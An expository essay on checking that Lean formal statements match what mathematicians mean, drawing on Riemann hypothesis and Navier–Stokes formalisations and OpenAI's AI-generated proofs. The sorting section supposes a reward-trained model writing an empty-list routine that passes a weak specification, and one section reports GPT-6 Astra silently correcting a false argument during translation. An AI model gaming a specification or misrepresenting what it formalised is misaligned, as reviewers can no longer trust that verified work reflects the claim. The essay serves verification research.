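$$\zeta(s)=0,\quad s \neq 1,\quad s \neq -2(n+1) \text{ for every } n \in \mathbb{N} \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; \mathrm{Re}(s)=\tfrac12.$$

To check Lean's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, a reader needs to know two of Lean's conventions. The natural numbers start at 0, so the excluded zeros, $-2(n+1)$, are −2, −4 and so on. If the natural numbers started at 1, as in many textbooks, the formula would not exclude the zero at −2, and the statement would be false. Lean also gives every function a value everywhere, even where mathematicians leave it undefined. The zeta function is undefined at 1, so the statement includes the condition $s \neq 1$ to make Lean's value there irrelevant.

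The definition of $\zeta$ is harder to review because it depends on several layers of other definitions. But Mathlib has theorems showing that $\zeta(s)$ is the sum of $1/n^s$ over all positive whole numbers $n$ when $\mathrm{Re}(s) > 1$, and that $\zeta$ is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Only one function has both properties, so a reader who understands these two theorems can skip the underlying definitions. In the forum discussion *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025), the mathematician Elliot Glazer judged that people had scrutinised this statement thoroughly; most formal statements get far fewer readers.

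### What the screen shows

Suppose a proof assistant proves that $10 - (4 - 3) = 9$, but its printing program leaves out the brackets. The user sees $10 - 4 - 3 = 9$, which by the usual convention means $3 = 9$. The kernel worked correctly, but the user believes that it proved something false.

Freek Wiedijk called a system *Pollack-consistent* if it can't mislead users in this way. The name refers to Pollack's question of whether the derived statement is the one the author claims. In practice, the system has to read its own output correctly, so that for every theorem $\varphi$,

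$$\mathrm{parse}(\mathrm{print}(\varphi)) = \varphi.$$

Tan and colleagues proved that if their SAT checker prints a formula and reads the text back, it gets the original formula. Wiedijk showed that many proof assistants failed this requirement for theorems, and that a small change to the printing code could fix the problem. For example, the system can read each theorem's printed text back before displaying it, and add brackets and types if the result differs from the original.

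This doesn't protect users from misleading definitions. If an author defines "+" as multiplication, the system will print $2 + 3 = 6$ and read it back correctly.

Mark Adams designed HOL Zero, a small relative of HOL Light, to be Pollack-consistent. Its printer adds types wherever two different expressions would otherwise look the same. Adams also argued for *proof auditing*, in which an outsider checks a finished formalisation. His main example was Flyspeck, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture. The auditor replays the recorded proof in a second system, such as HOL Zero, and then reads the final theorem, its definitions and its axioms as that system displays them. The auditor doesn't have to trust the original system's kernel or printer, or understand the proof.

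### A sorting routine that returns nothing

Suppose a programmer wants a routine that sorts lists of numbers, and specifies only that its output must be in order. A routine that always returns the empty list satisfies this specification, because an empty list has no two elements in the wrong order. A sound verifier will accept it. An AI model trained with rewards for verified programs may well write this routine because it is so short.

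The repair is to require that the output also be a permutation of the input. In other words, every value $v$ must occur equally often in both:

$$\mathrm{count}(v, f(x)) = \mathrm{count}(v, x) \quad\text{for all } v.$$

Weaker repairs leave gaps. The table shows what different routines might return for the list [3, 1, 3]:

| Output | In order | Same length | Same set of values | Permutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
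| [ ] | yes | no | no | no |
| [0, 0, 0] | yes | yes | no | no |
| [1, 3] | yes | no | yes | no |
| [1, 1, 3] | yes | yes | yes | no |
| [3, 1, 3] | no | yes | yes | yes |
| [1, 3, 3] | yes | yes | yes | yes |

A list of numbers has only one ordered permutation, so the repaired specification determines the output completely. It does not determine the output for records sorted by date, because two records with the same date can appear in either order.

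An assumption that nothing satisfies can have the same effect as a missing requirement. Suppose the routine has to handle only lists without duplicates, and the programmer writes this assumption as $x_i \neq x_j$ for all positions $i$ and $j$, forgetting to add that $i$ and $j$ must differ. When $i = j$, this requires an element to differ from itself, so only the empty list satisfies the assumption. A routine that returns its input unchanged now meets the full specification, including the permutation requirement. The programmer could have found the mistake by trying to prove that [3, 1, 2] satisfies the assumption.

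### Twelve statements instead of 249 pages

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI released ten results on problems on which no one had made progress for at least a decade. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal model found the arguments, people used the same model to write them up, and the model then formalised each one in Lean. OpenAI took responsibility for their correctness.

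The manuscript has 249 pages, but noze points out that a file in the repository lists twelve main results, with each Lean statement's name, the file that contains it and the axioms it uses. A reader who wants to know what the kernel accepted can start with those twelve statements. Quartz (2026) took the absence of `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, to mean that every step was verified. That may be right about the proofs, but it doesn't show that the Lean statements match the manuscript's claims.

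Reviewers also have to read the definitions behind the twelve statements. One of the results is that some group is not *sofic*, which roughly means that finite permutations can't approximate it. If the Lean definition of "sofic" were too strict, more groups would fail it, and the theorem might be easy to prove. If it were too loose, the theorem would be harder to prove, but a proof would still establish the intended result. Reviewers with limited time should therefore look first for errors that make a theorem easier to prove.

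The same file gives the review status as "agent-reviewed", and noze notes that peer review had not yet begun. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that a later, much larger release from OpenAI contained more than 700 manuscripts, three of which were withdrawn within two days because experts had found a significant error. About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, or roughly 300 formal statements. A single expert reviewing one statement a day would need more than a working year to review them all.

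### Which Navier–Stokes question?

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the Clay Institute's prize problem asks whether a smooth flow always stays smooth. The institute accepts a proof of any one of four statements, labeled A to D. Under A and B, every suitable smooth flow stays smooth forever if no outside force acts on it. Under C and D, some smooth starting flow and some smooth force have no solution that stays smooth for all time. A and C could both be true, because C allows an outside force and A doesn't.

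In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of statements C and D. In its example, a smooth force acts on a fluid that starts at rest, and the fluid's speed grows without limit in finite time. Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* reports that mathematicians were debating whether this answered the original question. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, the published proof supported a narrower claim than the one first announced.

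Charles Fefferman, who wrote the institute's official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine (*AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*) that he was thrilled it had been solved. He seems right on the official wording, since C is one of the four statements. But people who wanted to know whether a fluid can break down without a force still have no answer. Removing the force from OpenAI's example doesn't help, because the fluid starts at rest and would stay at rest. A proof checker can't settle this dispute, because the two sides disagree about which question matters.

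### Three mistakes in stating the problem

Earlier in the year, members of the Lean forum had found that a published Lean version of the problem was badly wrong. In the discussion *Budden's claims about Navier Stokes* (Freeman, 2026), Tomas Skrivan pointed out two faults. A solution that lasted forever had to have a duration that was both a real number and infinite, which is impossible. The statement also let the prover choose the region in which the equations had to hold, including the empty region, where every equation holds. Its writer had set a default region, apparently believing that nobody could change it. Mirek Olšák used these faults to prove in a few lines that no lasting smooth solution exists and that no solution ever breaks down.

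Skrivan then posted a replacement with a new fault. It left out the Clay Institute's condition that the starting flow be incompressible, meaning that no fluid spreads out from a point or collects there. It still required the solution to be incompressible at every later moment. Anyone could therefore "prove" a breakdown by starting with a flow that spreads out from a point, because no smooth solution can begin that way. Nobody in the discussion mentioned the omission.

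Skrivan later submitted his work to Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's collection of open problems in Lean, and its reviewers may have caught the fault. But one of them, Yaël Dillies, admitted having accepted wrong statements only the week before.

### When the paper and the Lean proof differ

A correct statement with a valid Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is right. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares OpenAI's paper with its Lean code and finds that some lemmas differ. One lemma in the paper bounds $m$ derivatives of a function using bounds on $m+4$ derivatives of another function, while the Lean version requires bounds on $m+5$. The paper's lemma is therefore slightly stronger than the one Lean checked.

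This can happen because an AI translator succeeds as soon as Lean accepts *some* proof of the theorem. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a false argument for the true claim that

$$x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 \ge 0 \quad\text{for } x \ge -1.$$

The original argument incorrectly factorised the left-hand side as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ instead of $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. When asked for a Lean version of the argument, the model returned a valid proof with the correct factorisation. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof might have concluded that the original argument was right.

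Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written Navier–Stokes proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The difference between the proofs doesn't matter to people who need only the theorem, but a mathematician who reuses the lemma with $m+4$ derivatives relies on an unchecked argument.

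### Making review smaller and more reliable

Rute wanted the Lean community to prepare Comparator challenge files for famous open problems, so that nobody could claim a proof of a statement they had written to suit themselves. Ideally, these files would use only definitions from Mathlib. At the time, Formal Conjectures had over 4,000 lines of its own supporting code, so a short theorem in that collection could depend on definitions that few people had read.

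Definitions in a shared library have more users, so a wrong one is likely to break somebody's proof. Lean's formalisation leaderboard therefore asks for problems that people can state mostly with Mathlib's definitions, plus perhaps a page of additions. But an error in a shared definition affects every statement that uses it. Dillies expected people to find simple errors in Formal Conjectures quickly, since many AI companies test their models on it, but noted that those companies may have a reason to keep their corrections secret.

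Tests can find errors that readers overlook. Eric Wieser suggested stating known results alongside each open problem, because an AI system would probably reach those first and expose mistakes. For example, mathematicians know that a sufficiently gentle starting flow stays smooth forever. Under Skrivan's definitions, this theorem would be false, because a gentle flow can still spread out from a point. Trying to prove it would have exposed the missing condition. Programmers can also keep a set of wrong programs that the specification must reject, such as the routine that always returns an empty list.

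*Mutation* generates such tests automatically by making small changes to a program or its specification. If a tool deletes a line from the sorting routine and the result still verifies, either the line was unnecessary or the specification is too weak, and a reviewer has to work out which. A tool can also replace the conclusion with its opposite. Under the faulty assumption about duplicates, a verifier can prove both that the output of a nonempty list is in order and that it isn't, which shows that no nonempty list satisfies the assumption.

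Two people can also formalise the same requirement separately and prove their versions equivalent. This works well for the sorting specification, where the proof has to show that both versions accept the same programs. It works badly for a theorem that somebody has already proved, because any two true statements are logically equivalent. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, so is the claim that it holds exactly when $1 + 1 = 2$. Reviewers therefore have to compare the two sets of definitions one by one. Even then, both people may have misread the original in the same way, like the students in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

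AI reviewers are fast. GPT-6 Astra took just over three minutes to find each of the two main discrepancies that Bastounis and colleagues describe. But the researchers had told it where to look and that they suspected a mistranslation, so this doesn't show how many discrepancies it would find without those hints. People can check an error that an AI reviewer reports, but a report of no errors is only weak evidence that the statement is correct, especially if the same model wrote it.

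In the discussion about standards, Timothy Chow thought that famous conjectures were the easier case. An ordinary lemma in a new paper has no agreed formal version, and a typical referee would struggle to tell whether the Lean statement matches it. Most specifications for software and AI systems are like the ordinary lemma, because each describes one product and few people outside the company have a reason to read it.

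### How many errors do reviewers miss?

Boris Alexeev, another participant in that discussion, considered wrong formal statements the biggest problem when nobody is trying to cheat. A commenter on Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) also thought they were a more likely cause of failure than bugs in Lean. These discussions contain examples but no error rates. Dillies did not say how many statements the reviewers had accepted correctly. HACL\*'s developers found specification errors twice in nine years, but this doesn't show how many they missed.

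A project can estimate its own reviewers' error rate by planting mistakes. If a reviewer finds 15 of 20 altered statements, they miss about a quarter of mistakes of that type, although real mistakes may be subtler. Another method needs two reviewers who work separately. If one finds $a$ errors, the other finds $b$, and $c$ of these are the same, the total number of errors is roughly

$$N \approx \frac{ab}{c}.$$

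Suppose one reviewer finds 6 errors in a specification and a second finds 5, with 3 in common. The second reviewer found half of the first's errors, so those 5 are probably about half of the total, which suggests about 10 errors. Together the reviewers found 8, so about 2 remain. The estimate is too low if some errors are hard for both reviewers to find. Two copies of the same AI model would probably find and miss many of the same errors, and their close agreement would make the specification look safer than it is.
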